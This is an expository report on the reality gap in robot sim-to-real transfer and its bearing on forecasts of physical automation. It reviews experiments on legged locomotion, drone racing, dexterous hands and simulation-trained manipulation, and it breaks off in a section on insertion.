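# Forecasting the speed of physical automation from the record of sim-to-real transfer

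## What the reality gap is and why it bears on forecasts

By late 2026, AI systems write software and prove theorems at or above the level of human experts, but people still do most of the work of handling objects. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes programmers who state what they want and leave the coding to AI agents, and models that have solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that robots were already delivering food, carrying goods through warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure, but that most tasks involving handling or assembling things had not left the laboratory. The clearest exception was warehouse picking, where the owner can design the building around the robot.

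Understanding AI (2026), a technology newsletter, points out that most physical labor consists of manipulating objects, such as packing boxes, hammering nails, or flipping hamburgers. A forecast of how fast AI will automate physical work is therefore largely a forecast of when robots will handle objects reliably, and at what price.

Lee explains the contrast by the ease of practicing code and mathematics. A program runs by the same rules in a training environment as on a customer's computer, and a computer can check a proof written in the language Lean, so what a model learns in training carries over to real use. A robot can practice that easily only in a simulator, and every simulator differs from the world in some way. A *policy* is the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. The *reality gap* is the set of differences between a simulator and the world that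 make a policy trained in the simulator perform worse in the world. *Sim-to-real transfer* means running a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot. The transfer is *zero-shot* if the policy gets no further training on real data from the robot, task or place in question.

The gap matters to a forecaster because it determines what it takes to make robots more skilled. A company can use more computing if skills transfer from simulation, but otherwise it has to collect experience in the physical world, which happens only as fast as people and machines can work.

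### How a policy learns

Engineers at the humanoid robot company Figure taught their machine to walk by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. According to Understanding AI, they built a digital copy of the robot inside a physics simulator and had it try to walk millions of times. In each attempt, the policy repeatedly receives simulated sensor readings and outputs a movement, the simulator computes what happens next, and a scoring rule assigns a reward. Training changes the policy to raise its expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In simulation, no hardware breaks and thousands of copies can practice at once. Figure said it obtained years' worth of practice in a few hours.

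The method stalls when success is very rare, because there is nothing to reinforce. A simulated hand that moves at random may make millions of attempts without once driving a nail. Engineers can add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as touching the hammer and then lifting it, but this "reward shaping" takes a lot of labor and carries over poorly from one task to the next. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI recounts, a simulated hand with shaped rewards needed 50 hours of training to learn hammering, and its grip was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations added, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

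Learning from demonstrations is called imitation learning. A script can produce the demonstrations in a simulator, because the software stores the exact position of every object and can compute a path for the gripper. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, generated 5,704 hours of such demonstrations across 94,200 simulated environments. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks has 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI.

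The alternative is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, either to do the work or to record training examples. To record an example, Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), a person steers the robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer logs the robot's state and the camera images. In a method called behavioral cloning, a model is then trained to predict the operator's next action, such as a set of joint angles, from a single moment of the recording. Teleoperation's great advantage is that the physics is real and the robot can make the recorded motions. But every robot in use needs an operator, who often can't feel what the gripper touches, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings ends up being useful. Recording is also slow. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, reports that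 Google's RT-1 project needed 13 robots and 17 months to record roughly 130,000 demonstrations.

Video of people at work is even cheaper, and several startups now collect it. He and Xu warn against treating it as equivalent, because ordinary video contains no robot commands and very little information about force or contact.

### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is a property of the simulator. Its part due to physics, for example, is

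G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ],

where T gives the probabilities of what happens next when the robot takes action a in state s, D measures how far the simulated probabilities lie from the real ones, and E averages over the states and actions that occur in the real world. A matching formula covers the sensors. The *performance gap* belongs to a particular policy: G_perf = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the difference between its return in simulation and its return in reality.

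Because the average runs over situations the robot actually meets, the same simulator can be nearly perfect for one task and useless for another. Brian Machado, who heads the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that walking and dancing are the easy case because "the floor doesn't do anything." By contrast, a hammer shifts in the hand, and a pillow changes shape. A small performance gap doesn't prove skill, since a policy that fails in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. A forecaster therefore needs the real-world score as well as the gap.

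Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes into four groups:

- Dynamics and contact: simulators simplify friction and treat most bodies as rigid, so a grasp that holds in simulation slips on the real object.
- Sensing: simulated cameras leave out lens flare and other flaws, so a policy may fail to recognize an object under real light.
- Actuation: a simulated motor delivers its torque at once and a real one lags, which makes fast movements jerky or unstable.
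- System design: messages inside a real robot arrive late or get lost, and the robot freezes in a way that never occurred in training.

Even small errors can make a robot fail. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a rigid gripper lifted the object in only 36.7% of trials after the table was raised by 6 millimeters.

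Reinforcement learning also makes simulator errors more harmful than their size would suggest, because it searches for any behavior that raises the reward, including behavior that exploits a flaw in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites navigation policies that took shortcuts through space no robot could cross. More training in the same flawed simulator can entrench such shortcuts.

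### Four remedies

*Domain randomization* means varying a simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the real world falls within the range covered by training. The policy is trained with thousands of friction values instead of one, along with varying masses, delays, textures and lighting, to raise its average return across all of them. This makes the policy more cautious, so a robot trained for many different floors may walk more stiffly than the actual floor requires. According to He and Xu, engineers still choose the ranges largely by experience.

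A second approach, called system identification, is to run the real robot, record how it responds, and adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays until the simulated robot moves the same way. Different parameter values can sometimes fit the same measurements. Aljalbout and colleagues note that if a block resists a push, it may be heavy, or the table may be rough, or both. If the simulator's equations have the wrong form, adjusting the parameters will not fix them, so researchers train a neural network to correct the output.

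Engineers can also rebuild a real scene in simulation, using software that turns photographs or scans of a room such as a kitchen into a three-dimensional copy where the robot can practice. World Labs presents this as a product in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). The company bought a robotics firm, SceniX, in July 2026 to turn single physical tasks into many reusable simulated ones. Appearance is easier to copy than movement, because a scan shows what a cupboard looks like, but it is hard to infer how its door swings if nobody opened it during the recording.

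The last remedy is to train on a mix of many simulated examples and fewer real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues cite gains from this both for policies that work from camera images and for larger robot models, but someone still has to collect the real examples. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) argues more broadly that simulation is only as dependable as the real-world data engineers use to calibrate it.

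Experts disagree about how far these methods can go. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Allen Institute project, told Understanding AI that enough diversity in simulation can overcome the gap, and Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, holds a similar view. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed did not share their optimism. The Allen Institute team kept to rigid and jointed objects and left cloth, rope, food and tight insertions as open problems. In their reading of the literature, He and Xu similarly find that a better picture of a scene does not correct a bad model of contact, and that success with rigid objects is little evidence of success with soft ones.

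Progress may be faster than this record suggests, because a simulator is software and AI is now very good at software. He and Xu describe language models that already write the reward functions and choose the randomization ranges, with results that match human-designed versions. This removes expert labor from the process, but a person or robot would probably still have to measure physical properties such as the friction of a particular cloth on a particular gripper.

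### Robot foundation models

Until recently, engineers trained a separate policy for each task. A *robot foundation model* is a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many robots and tasks. A *vision-language-action model* is a robot foundation model that takes images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements. Developers usually build one on a model already trained on images and text from the web. That data teaches the model what cups and sinks are but contains almost no examples of how to move an arm. He and Xu cite findings that training on movements can erode the understanding the model gained from the web.

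Rivière and Denain report that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now uses a foundation model. For pretraining data, Skild relies on massive simulation across many robot bodies, Generalist on recordings of real robots, and 1X on models that generate video. All the companies still fine-tune on examples of the specific task to get their best results. This makes the extra data needed for each further job or building more important to forecasts than what it takes to teach a robot one job. If that amount falls toward zero, automation could spread quickly. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who designs test tasks for humanoid robots, told Béchard, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that each step toward generalization seems to take about ten times more data.

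### From transfer to a forecast

A forecaster who starts from a policy that works in a laboratory has to estimate six more things to predict how soon the economy could be automated. Different evidence bears on each.

| Link | What a forecaster estimates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Which tasks robots can learn in simulation | Transfer experiments; comparisons of simulated and real scores |
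| Data | How much real experience the other tasks need | Data-scaling studies |
| Reliability | How often robots fail or need help in ordinary use | Trials in unfamiliar places; records of deployed fleets |
| Production | How many robots factories can build, and how soon | Output figures; supply of parts |
| Growth | How fast output rises once robots help to make robots | Growth models |
| Distribution of power | Whether one state pulls far ahead | National shares of production, read together with growth models |

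Much of the evidence about transfer consists of simulated scores, so it has to be interpreted with care. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, warns that high performance in simulation often does not predict success on a real robot.

Reliability should be considered separately because errors compound. If failures are independent and the robot can't recover from them, a robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will complete the job in about 90% of attempts. A policy can therefore look nearly ready in a demonstration and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised for an hour. Each *intervention*, when a human has to help an autonomous robot or take over from it, also reduces the labor the robot saves.

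The later links concern quantities of hardware. A better control policy cannot make up for a factory's shortage of reducers, the precision gearboxes in robot joints that trade motor speed for torque. The growth link adds the possibility of an *industrial explosion*, accelerating growth in physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Its pace depends on the *doubling time*, here the time the number of robots takes to double, and affects *takeoff speed*, how quickly the world moves from AI of roughly human ability to a transformed economy. The question about power is whether such a world stays *multipolar*, with several states or groups holding comparable power, or whether one of them gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

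The later links also feed back into the earlier ones. Robots at work record *fleet data*, which can train better policies, which lead to more deployments. Pathak calls the start of this loop a chicken-and-egg problem, because robots have to be somewhat useful before anyone will pay to have them collect experience. Weak transfer today could therefore delay all the later links, or it could matter little if a few firms pay for enough teleoperation to get past that threshold of usefulness. The record of past robotics forecasts helps in judging such cases because it shows how far, and in which direction, experts misjudged the path from demonstration to use.

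## Experiments in which simulation training transferred: walking and flight

Legged walking has the strongest record of transfer from simulation. Before 2019, engineers mostly wrote the controllers of walking robots by hand, as a chain of modules. One module modeled the robot as a point mass on a weightless leg and computed where the next foot should land. The next planned a path for the foot, and the last drove the motors to follow it. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that highly trained engineers spent months tuning such a controller, then had to repeat the work for every new robot and sometimes for every new maneuver. Reinforcement learning on the physical robot was hardly practical, because it took weeks or months of continuous trial and error and the robot could lurch unpredictably.

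### The ETH Zurich quadrupeds

Hwangbo's team at ETH Zurich trained a neural network in simulation to control ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. The robot's body was easy to simulate, because rigid links on good bearings behave much as textbook mechanics predicts. The motors were harder, because each of the 12 joints acts through a spring, and the electronics and software add delays. The team spent more than a week tuning a conventional motor model, but the robot fell before completing a single step when it ran a policy trained with that model.

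The team replaced the equations with a small network trained on measurements of the real joints. They recorded the joints for less than four minutes while the legs stepped and people pushed the robot, which gave over a million samples. The network learned to predict each joint's torque from its recent speeds and position errors. With this network as its actuator model, the simulator still ran about a thousand times faster than real time. The team also trained on 30 versions of the robot, with link masses varying by up to 15%. No training session took more than eleven hours on one desktop computer.

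The real ANYmal robot's average speed differed from the commanded speed by 2.2%, compared with 1.1% in simulation. The robot ran at 1.5 meters per second, 25% above its previous record, and a separate policy got it back on its feet from all nine fallen poses tested. The tests took place on flat laboratory floors.

A year later, the same laboratory tested the method outdoors in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020). The policy used no cameras, only measurements of the robot's joints and body motion. The simulated ground in training was always rigid, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, undergrowth and running water. In a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, the policy controlled two robots in four 60-minute underground missions without a failure. The team also tested the robot with a 10-kilogram load,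 almost a quarter of its weight, although training had included no such load. In ten trials per step height, the loaded robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimeters, while the best hand-designed controller climbed none with the same load.

The result suggests that a policy's performance isn't strictly limited by how accurately its simulator models the world. Nobody had simulated snow, but snow mostly affects a leg by making the foot land late, sink or slide, and training had included many similar disturbances from irregular footholds and sideways pushes.

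### One training pipeline, step by step

Lee and colleagues trained their policy in two stages, with a teacher and a student, and many laboratories now use this method. In *LadderMan*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a version of it to get a Unitree G1, a 1.3-meter humanoid, to climb ladders.

1. **Parallel simulation.** On a single graphics processor, 4,096 simulated robots practice at once. They start from one motion-capture recording of a climb.
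2. **Randomized parameters.** The simulator varies the robot's link masses by up to 10%, the ladder's tilt by up to a degree and the rung spacing by up to a centimeter. It also varies friction and the shape of the rungs.
3. **Teachers.** Reinforcement learning trains several teacher policies, each for a different ladder geometry. A teacher receives facts that the real robot cannot measure directly, such as its exact position relative to the ladder. This makes the problem much easier. When Lee and colleagues tried to train their walking policy without a teacher, it failed to learn in a reasonable time.
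4. **Student.** A single student policy receives only what the real robot's sensors supply, which here means joint and balance readings and depth images. The student climbs in simulation, and training pulls its actions toward those the teacher would have taken in the same situation. Because the student's own mistakes create these situations, it also learns how to recover. Reinforcement learning continues alongside the imitation.
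5. **Deployment.** The team copies the student to the robot's onboard computer, a zero-shot transfer.

The robot climbed three real ladders at about human speed, succeeding in 9, 6 and 7 of 10 attempts respectively. When the team left reinforcement learning out of the student's training, the successes fell to 2, 0 and 0. Leaving out a pretrained vision model that cleaned up the real depth images cut them to 3, 0 and 2.

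It may seem odd that a student can match a teacher that has more information. In the walking experiment, the student received a history of joint readings instead of a single snapshot, and training minimized

L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²,

where a is the student's action, l is its internal summary of the terrain, and the bars mark the teacher's versions. The second term makes the student reconstruct hidden facts from their effects. A foot that stops early has probably hit a step, for instance. The real robot responded to such a collision by lifting the foot higher on the next swing, a reflex that nobody had programmed.

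### Domain randomization on one parameter

The randomizing step has a compact definition. Let ξ stand for a full set of simulator parameters, and let J_ξ(π) be the expected return of policy π in a simulator with those parameters. Domain randomization looks for

π* = arg max_π E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J_ξ(π) ],

where p is the distribution from which the engineers draw the parameters. A parameter value to which p gives no weight has no influence on the result.

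For example, a foot grips as long as its horizontal push is no more than μ times the weight on it, where μ is the friction coefficient. If engineers draw μ uniformly between 0.4 and 1.0 in training and the policy can't sense it, the policy will tend to keep each foot's push below 0.4 times the weight on it, which limits the robot's acceleration to about 3.9 meters per second squared.

On a real floor with μ = 0.6, which is inside the range, the foot holds, and the only loss is in performance, since the floor would have allowed a push of 5.9. On wet tile with μ = 0.2, the same push is twice what the floor can resist, and the foot slides. Training never penalized this because no simulated floor was that slippery. Extending the range down to 0.1 would make the policy more cautious on every floor, which is another reason to give the student a history of readings so it can infer the grip and adjust.

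Performance often declines gradually toward the edge of the range. Zhao and colleagues tested their climbing policy on simulated ladders of many shapes. It succeeded more than 95% of the time at moderate angles and rung spacings, but about 57% of the time near the extremes.

### The drone that beat champions

Caution is a greater disadvantage in a race. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous quadcopter that raced three human champions around a 75-meter lap with seven gates. Swift carried its own camera and computer, and its weight, shape and propulsion matched those of the pilots' drones. It won 15 of 25 races, including most of its races against each pilot, and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

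The team trained the policy in 100 parallel simulations for 50 minutes on a workstation, without randomizing the drone's physics. They then flew this first policy on the real track for about 50 seconds, measured how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's, added those errors to the simulator and resumed training there. Because the data came from the real track, this was not zero-shot transfer. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise, a policy trained with domain randomization could not finish one lap, while Swift's method finished in every setting.

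The pilots had a week to practice on the course, so measuring it in advance did not give Swift an unfair advantage. Swift reacted faster, in 40 milliseconds against about 220 for the pilots, and had an inertial sensor, but its camera refreshed only a quarter as often as theirs. Its perception system assumed that the track would look as it had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail, and Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash.

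### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Two-legged machines fall more easily, but the same methods now work on them. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained one policy to imitate 700 hours of recorded human movement, minus the clips that the robot could not physically perform. Training took a week on 128 graphics processors. They then had a real G1 attempt 124 varied motions once each. It completed 123, and the simulated robot completed all 124. The average position error rose only from 22.3 millimeters in simulation to 25.7 on the real robot, but at the feet, which touch the ground, it rose from 29.0 to 53.7.

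Controllers are also becoming less tied to a particular body. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes one controller that ran on seven humanoid models and completed every real-world task. In a ten-second walking test, repeated five times, all seven held the commanded speed less accurately than in simulation. Full-size robots showed some of the larger gaps, which the researchers attribute to higher gear ratios and looser joints. Entry costs are falling too. *SONIC-K1* (2026) reports using a single graphics processor to port NVIDIA's approach to a smaller humanoid, with 97.4% success on unfamiliar motions in simulation.

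The statistics for more athletic feats are more limited. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a G1 climbing a 1.25-meter wall, nearly its own height, in 3.63 seconds, and finishing a 48-second course while people moved the obstacles, but it reports no success rate for these demonstrations. It does report rates for simulated tests, in which the amount of practice made a large difference. After training with 16,384 parallel simulations, the robot cleared a 76-centimeter obstacle at walking pace in 95% of trials, but with a quarter as many simulations it never cleared the obstacle. In *Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid returned 9 of 10 forehand lifts and 7 of 10 backhands.

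*Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative falls. Reinforcement learning favors low effort, so the simulated G1 learned to take short steps and put its feet on the nearest edge. Edges supported its feet in the simulator, but on real stairs the robot slipped and fell. The team then penalized any foot placement that overlapped an edge.

| Terrain | Simulated success, no penalty | Real success, no penalty | Simulated success, with penalty | Real success, with penalty |
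|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 8/10 | 100% | 10/10 |
| Stairs down | 99.8% | 6/10 | 99.95% | 10/10 |
| Deep gap | 99.9% | 3/10 | 100% | 8/10 |

The comparison is not exact, since the team used specialized stair policies on the real robot and a general one for the simulated scores. Even so, the real falls were almost impossible to predict from the simulated scores. Once people had seen the failure, it was easy to fix with a policy that kept away from edges, without a better model of friction there.

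Humanoid robots have improved quickly in public races. Of the 21 that started a Beijing half-marathon in 2025, six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours. In April 2026 the winning robot navigated autonomously and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). That was almost seven minutes faster than the human record. Race times depend on motors, batteries and cooling as well as on policies, so they are weaker evidence of progress in transfer than of progress in humanoids as a whole.

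### Why movement transfers

Four features of walking and flying seem to explain most of this success.

In walking, a foot touches the ground for only a fraction of a second, so an error in simulated friction has little time to build up, and the next step can correct it. A drone in flight touches nothing. The bodies involved are also mostly rigid, as simulators assume. The motors are the hardest part of the system to model, but they are part of the robot, so a team can measure them once and reuse the result on any terrain, whereas an object in a gripper has to be modeled afresh each time.

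Walking also tolerates small errors. In NVIDIA's trials, the robot's feet were off by more than five centimeters on average, yet it completed all but one motion. Aljalbout and colleagues point out more generally that a simulator needn't copy the world exactly if the policy can withstand the differences. Finally, the reward for walking is easy to specify. A simulator can score at every instant whether the robot is moving in the commanded direction without falling, whereas a well-folded shirt is harder to define.

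The exceptions fit this explanation. Ladder rungs and stair edges leave little room for a misplaced foot, and in several tests on them, real-world success rates dropped to between 60% and 80% while simulated rates stayed high. If the explanation is right, a forecaster should expect simulation to keep producing new kinds of movement at roughly the pace of computing and engineering effort, but should not assume the same for tasks that require long, precise contact.

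### Endurance and useful work

Most of these trials were short and few. Ten successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in four. Even the four DARPA missions total at most eight robot-hours, and eight hours without a failure would not rule out an average of one failure every two hours and 40 minutes. Zhu and colleagues' long-duration test lasted four minutes. One of the longest continuous runs on record is a marathon that the four-legged robot Raibo2 completed in 4 hours 19 minutes on one battery charge (Krywko, *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*).

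Simulators usually leave out heat and worn parts, and they seldom model batteries, whose falling voltage reduces the torque a motor can deliver. Heat already limits running robots. The developers of a humanoid that won a 400-meter race in August 2026 told Global Times, in *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), that fast arm swings can overheat its shoulders and that the hip joints become the concern over a half-marathon. The best evidence on wear is still Hwangbo and colleagues' encouraging report that their policies worked unchanged for more than three months on a heavily used robot, even after someone fitted a drive with a spring three times stiffer. A buyer would want evidence that policies keep working for years.

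The robots also did little work, and people usually chose where they went. An operator set the G1's speed and direction by remote control on the stairs, and the parkour robot also followed steering commands. The humanoid that climbed the ladder replaced a light bulb at the top, but a person teleoperated it for that task. *RESET* (2026) reports that a G1 doing four object-handling tasks by itself succeeded in 13 of 40 real attempts, compared with 84% in simulation, partly because its base shifted whenever its arms moved.

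## Experiments with hands and objects

Handling objects is a harder test of transfer than walking. OpenAI ran the most famous early experiments. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that had been on sale since 2005 but was so hard to control that few people used it. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to match one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets in a row.

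### OpenAI's block and Rubik's cube

The team randomized nearly everything in the simulator. Friction varied by 30% in either direction, the masses of the block and the hand by 50%, and the block's size by 5%. They also added effects the simulator left out, such as slack in the motors, delays, and small random pushes on the block. The policy had a memory, so it could infer the block's properties from the first seconds of handling. Learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience with all this variation and 3 years without it. The variation increased training time on OpenAI's computers from an hour and a half to 50 hours.

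On the real hand, the policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with 50 in simulation, and the ten real trials ranged from 1 to 50. A policy trained without any randomization had a median of zero. Leaving out only the physics variation, or only the added effects, gave a median of 2, and a policy without memory had a median of 3.5. With a different object, an eight-sided prism, the median fell from 30 in simulation to 5 in reality, and with a ball the hand never completed more than a few turns.

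A year later, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-picked ranges with *automatic domain randomization*, which widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Training starts in a single simulated environment that matches measurements of the real robot, so every range has zero width.
2. The algorithm picks one parameter, such as the cube's size, and sets it to the edge of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random from theirs.
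3. It averages the policy's success over many attempts at that edge. If the average p̄ is at least an upper threshold, the edge moves outward by a fixed step Δ. If p̄ is at or below a lower threshold, the edge moves back by Δ.
4. The policy keeps training on whatever the ranges now cover.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. The team measured the benefit of automatic ranges on the old block task. A policy trained with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 targets in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. One trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand, and the longest run reached 46.7 and 32.0. The 2018 policy's success had depended on tuning the simulator to one particular machine. When the team ran that policy again, its average on the real hand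 had dropped from 18.8 to 4.0, presumably because they had since modified the hand and the simulator.

For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the solution, and the hand only had to carry it out. Solving a full scramble took 43 moves: 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. In ten trials, the best policy got at least halfway six times and finished twice. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the policy had to rely on cameras for the angles, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

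If every move carried the same risk of failure, these results would imply a success rate of roughly 96% to 98% per move. Finishing the full scramble nine times out of ten would require about 99.8%, at least a tenfold reduction in the error rate.

The hand was far from being a product. It worked inside a cage where a motion-capture system tracked its fingertips, and it broke often enough that Andrychowicz and colleagues called breakage one of their main difficulties. Training for the cube ran for months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and the resulting skill applied only to the cube.

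OpenAI later closed the robotics team. According to VentureBeat's *openai disbands its robotics research team*, cofounder Wojciech Zaremba said that a shortage of data had held the work back. Although the team had simulated 13,000 years of practice, all of it was with one cube in one hand. Zaremba thought that pretraining on broad data, by contrast, delivered "IQ points" 100 times more cheaply. He also said that a robotics company would probably have continued. The closure is therefore better evidence of where OpenAI expected faster progress than of a limit to what simulation can teach a hand.

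### Why contact is hard to simulate

Contact forces appear abruptly. If g is the gap between a rigid fingertip and a rigid object, and f is the force pressing them together, then

g ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, and g · f = 0.

Two bodies can push on each other only when there is no gap between them, so a tiny error in position can change the force from zero to a firm push. Simulators usually soften this rule by letting bodies overlap slightly and pushing them apart with a force f = kδ, where δ is the depth of the overlap and k is a stiffness. With an illustrative stiffness of 10 newtons per millimeter, an error of half a millimeter changes the force by 5 newtons, about the weight of a half-liter bottle of water.

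Friction depends on how hard the fingers press. Two fingertips pressing on opposite sides of an object of weight W can hold it only if 2μf ≥ W, where μ is the friction coefficient and f is the force each fingertip applies, so an error in either μ or f can make the object slip. After a slip, the object sits differently in the hand, and the next movement starts from a position the policy may not account for. These errors persist until the hand can regrasp the object, whereas a walking robot gets a new foothold with every step.

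Touch sensors could reveal a slip as it happens, but they are hard to simulate too. The Shadow hand's sensors measured fluid pressure in a small balloon inside each fingertip. The reading depended on the force, but also on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact. The OpenAI team therefore gave the policy only the positions of the fingertips and the block.

Objects with moving parts need their own models. Akkaya and colleagues built their simulated cube from 26 pieces with 66 ways to move, and it jammed until they beveled the edges of the pieces by 1.4 millimeters. Soft objects are even harder to model, because a shirt can fold at any point, while six numbers are enough to describe a rigid object's position and orientation. In *SimWeaver*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same garment-handling movements in several simulators. In one, the cloth became unstable and the robot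 failed to grasp it, and in another, the cloth and the gripper passed through each other. A policy trained on such recordings learns movements that no real robot can make.

### MolmoBot: pick-and-place from simulation alone

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) avoided the hardest kinds of contact and tried to achieve transfer by using a large, varied set of training data. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes MolmoBot, a vision-language-action model trained on simulated demonstrations and no real robot data. The full dataset has 1.7 million trajectories for two robots.

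To make a demonstration, a script places objects in one of Ai2's simulated rooms and varies the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. It then ranks thousands of precomputed grasps, discards those that would cause a collision or that the arm cannot reach, and plans the motion in stages: approach, grasp, lift, carry and release. If the object falls, the script tries again, so the recordings also show how to recover. An hour of this data cost $2 to $5 in rented computing. By the team's estimate, one graphics processor produced data about 2.6 times as fast as one human demonstrator would.

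MolmoBot is built on a model already trained on real images, video and text. The team froze the part that processes images so that training on simulated scenes could not degrade it. The policy had never learned from a real robot, but this earlier training helped considerably with the visual side of the reality gap.

The team tested it on a Franka FR3, a single arm on a fixed base, in four rooms at two institutions. Each room had ten tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, with three attempts at each. The team compared it with π0 and π0.5, foundation models from the company Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. Both were trained further on DROID, an open collection of recordings from the same type of arm. The team also tested MolmoBot-Pi0, a policy that used π0's architecture but learned its movements only from Ai2's simulated data.

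| Policy | Robot data | Kitchen | Workroom | Bedroom | Office | All 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 70% | 90% | 87% | 70% | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated | 53% | 60% | 23% | 50% | 46.7% |
| π0.5 | Real | 63% | 27% | 10% | 57% | 39.2% |
| π0 | Real | 20% | 3% | 0% | 13% | 9.2% |

The paper attributes MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 to its data, but the control experiment supports only part of that claim. Changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed raised success from 9.2% to 46.7%. The further rise to 79.2% came with a different model that took an earlier camera frame as input along with the current one. MolmoBot-Pi0's lead over π0.5, 56 successes against 47, is small enough to be chance.

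The comparison also favored MolmoBot in ways that have little to do with simulation. Its training for this arm covered only picking things up and putting them down, while the competing models had learned a much wider range of tasks. It also benefited from training with cameras placed almost anywhere, whereas DROID's cameras mostly look over the robot's shoulder. In the kitchen, where the test camera was over the shoulder, MolmoBot succeeded in 21 of 30 trials, π0.5 in 19, and MolmoBot-Pi0 in 16. Robustness to camera position is an advantage for a buyer, but a company could also get it by recording real demonstrations from more angles.

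The door test went much worse. A version of MolmoBot trained only on doors controlled a wheeled, two-armed robot, the RB-Y1, which had three attempts to pull open each of three real doors. It grasped the handle in four of the nine attempts and opened the door in two, compared with a 77.7% success rate in simulation. Hardware faults occurred in five attempts, so the result is weak evidence of the policy's true success rate. But the robot also failed in all four attempts without a fault. It hit something with its base twice, reached its joint limits once and missed the handle once. Two of the doors had their handles on the right, which was less common in the training data.

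Ai2 concludes in its project announcement, *MolmoBot* (2026), that the bottleneck moves from collecting data by hand to designing better virtual worlds. In the paper, the team similarly argues that the barrier is less an irreducible gap between simulation and reality than a lack of large, diverse simulation. Their experiments support the claim about size, since policies trained to pick up objects succeeded more often on the real robot as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 25,000 and then to 50,000.

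The evidence that diversity helps is weaker. Increasing the number of object classes from 10 to 100 improved success in simulation, but the benefit soon leveled off on the real robot. Adding more simulated environments made little difference in simulation or on the real robot. The team suggests that a few classes already contain enough different shapes, and that the pretrained vision model handles unfamiliar surroundings. These tests had about 30 real trials per policy, in one room, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

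The more basic problem with Ai2's conclusion is that the team tested only tasks that current simulators can represent. MolmoBot is strong evidence that a developer can replace most real demonstrations with computing when the task is moving rigid household objects. It doesn't show whether scale would also work where the simulated physics is wrong, and other teams facing that problem have had to improve the physics.

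### Insertion, cloth and cable

Fitting a part into a hole leaves much less room for error than dropping a banana in a bowl. A peg can tilt by roughly c/L radians before it touches both sides of the hole, where c is the total clearance and L is the depth. In a hole 20 millimeters deep, a clearance of 0.5 millimeters allows 1.4 degrees of tilt, and 0.02 millimeters allows about 0.06 degrees.

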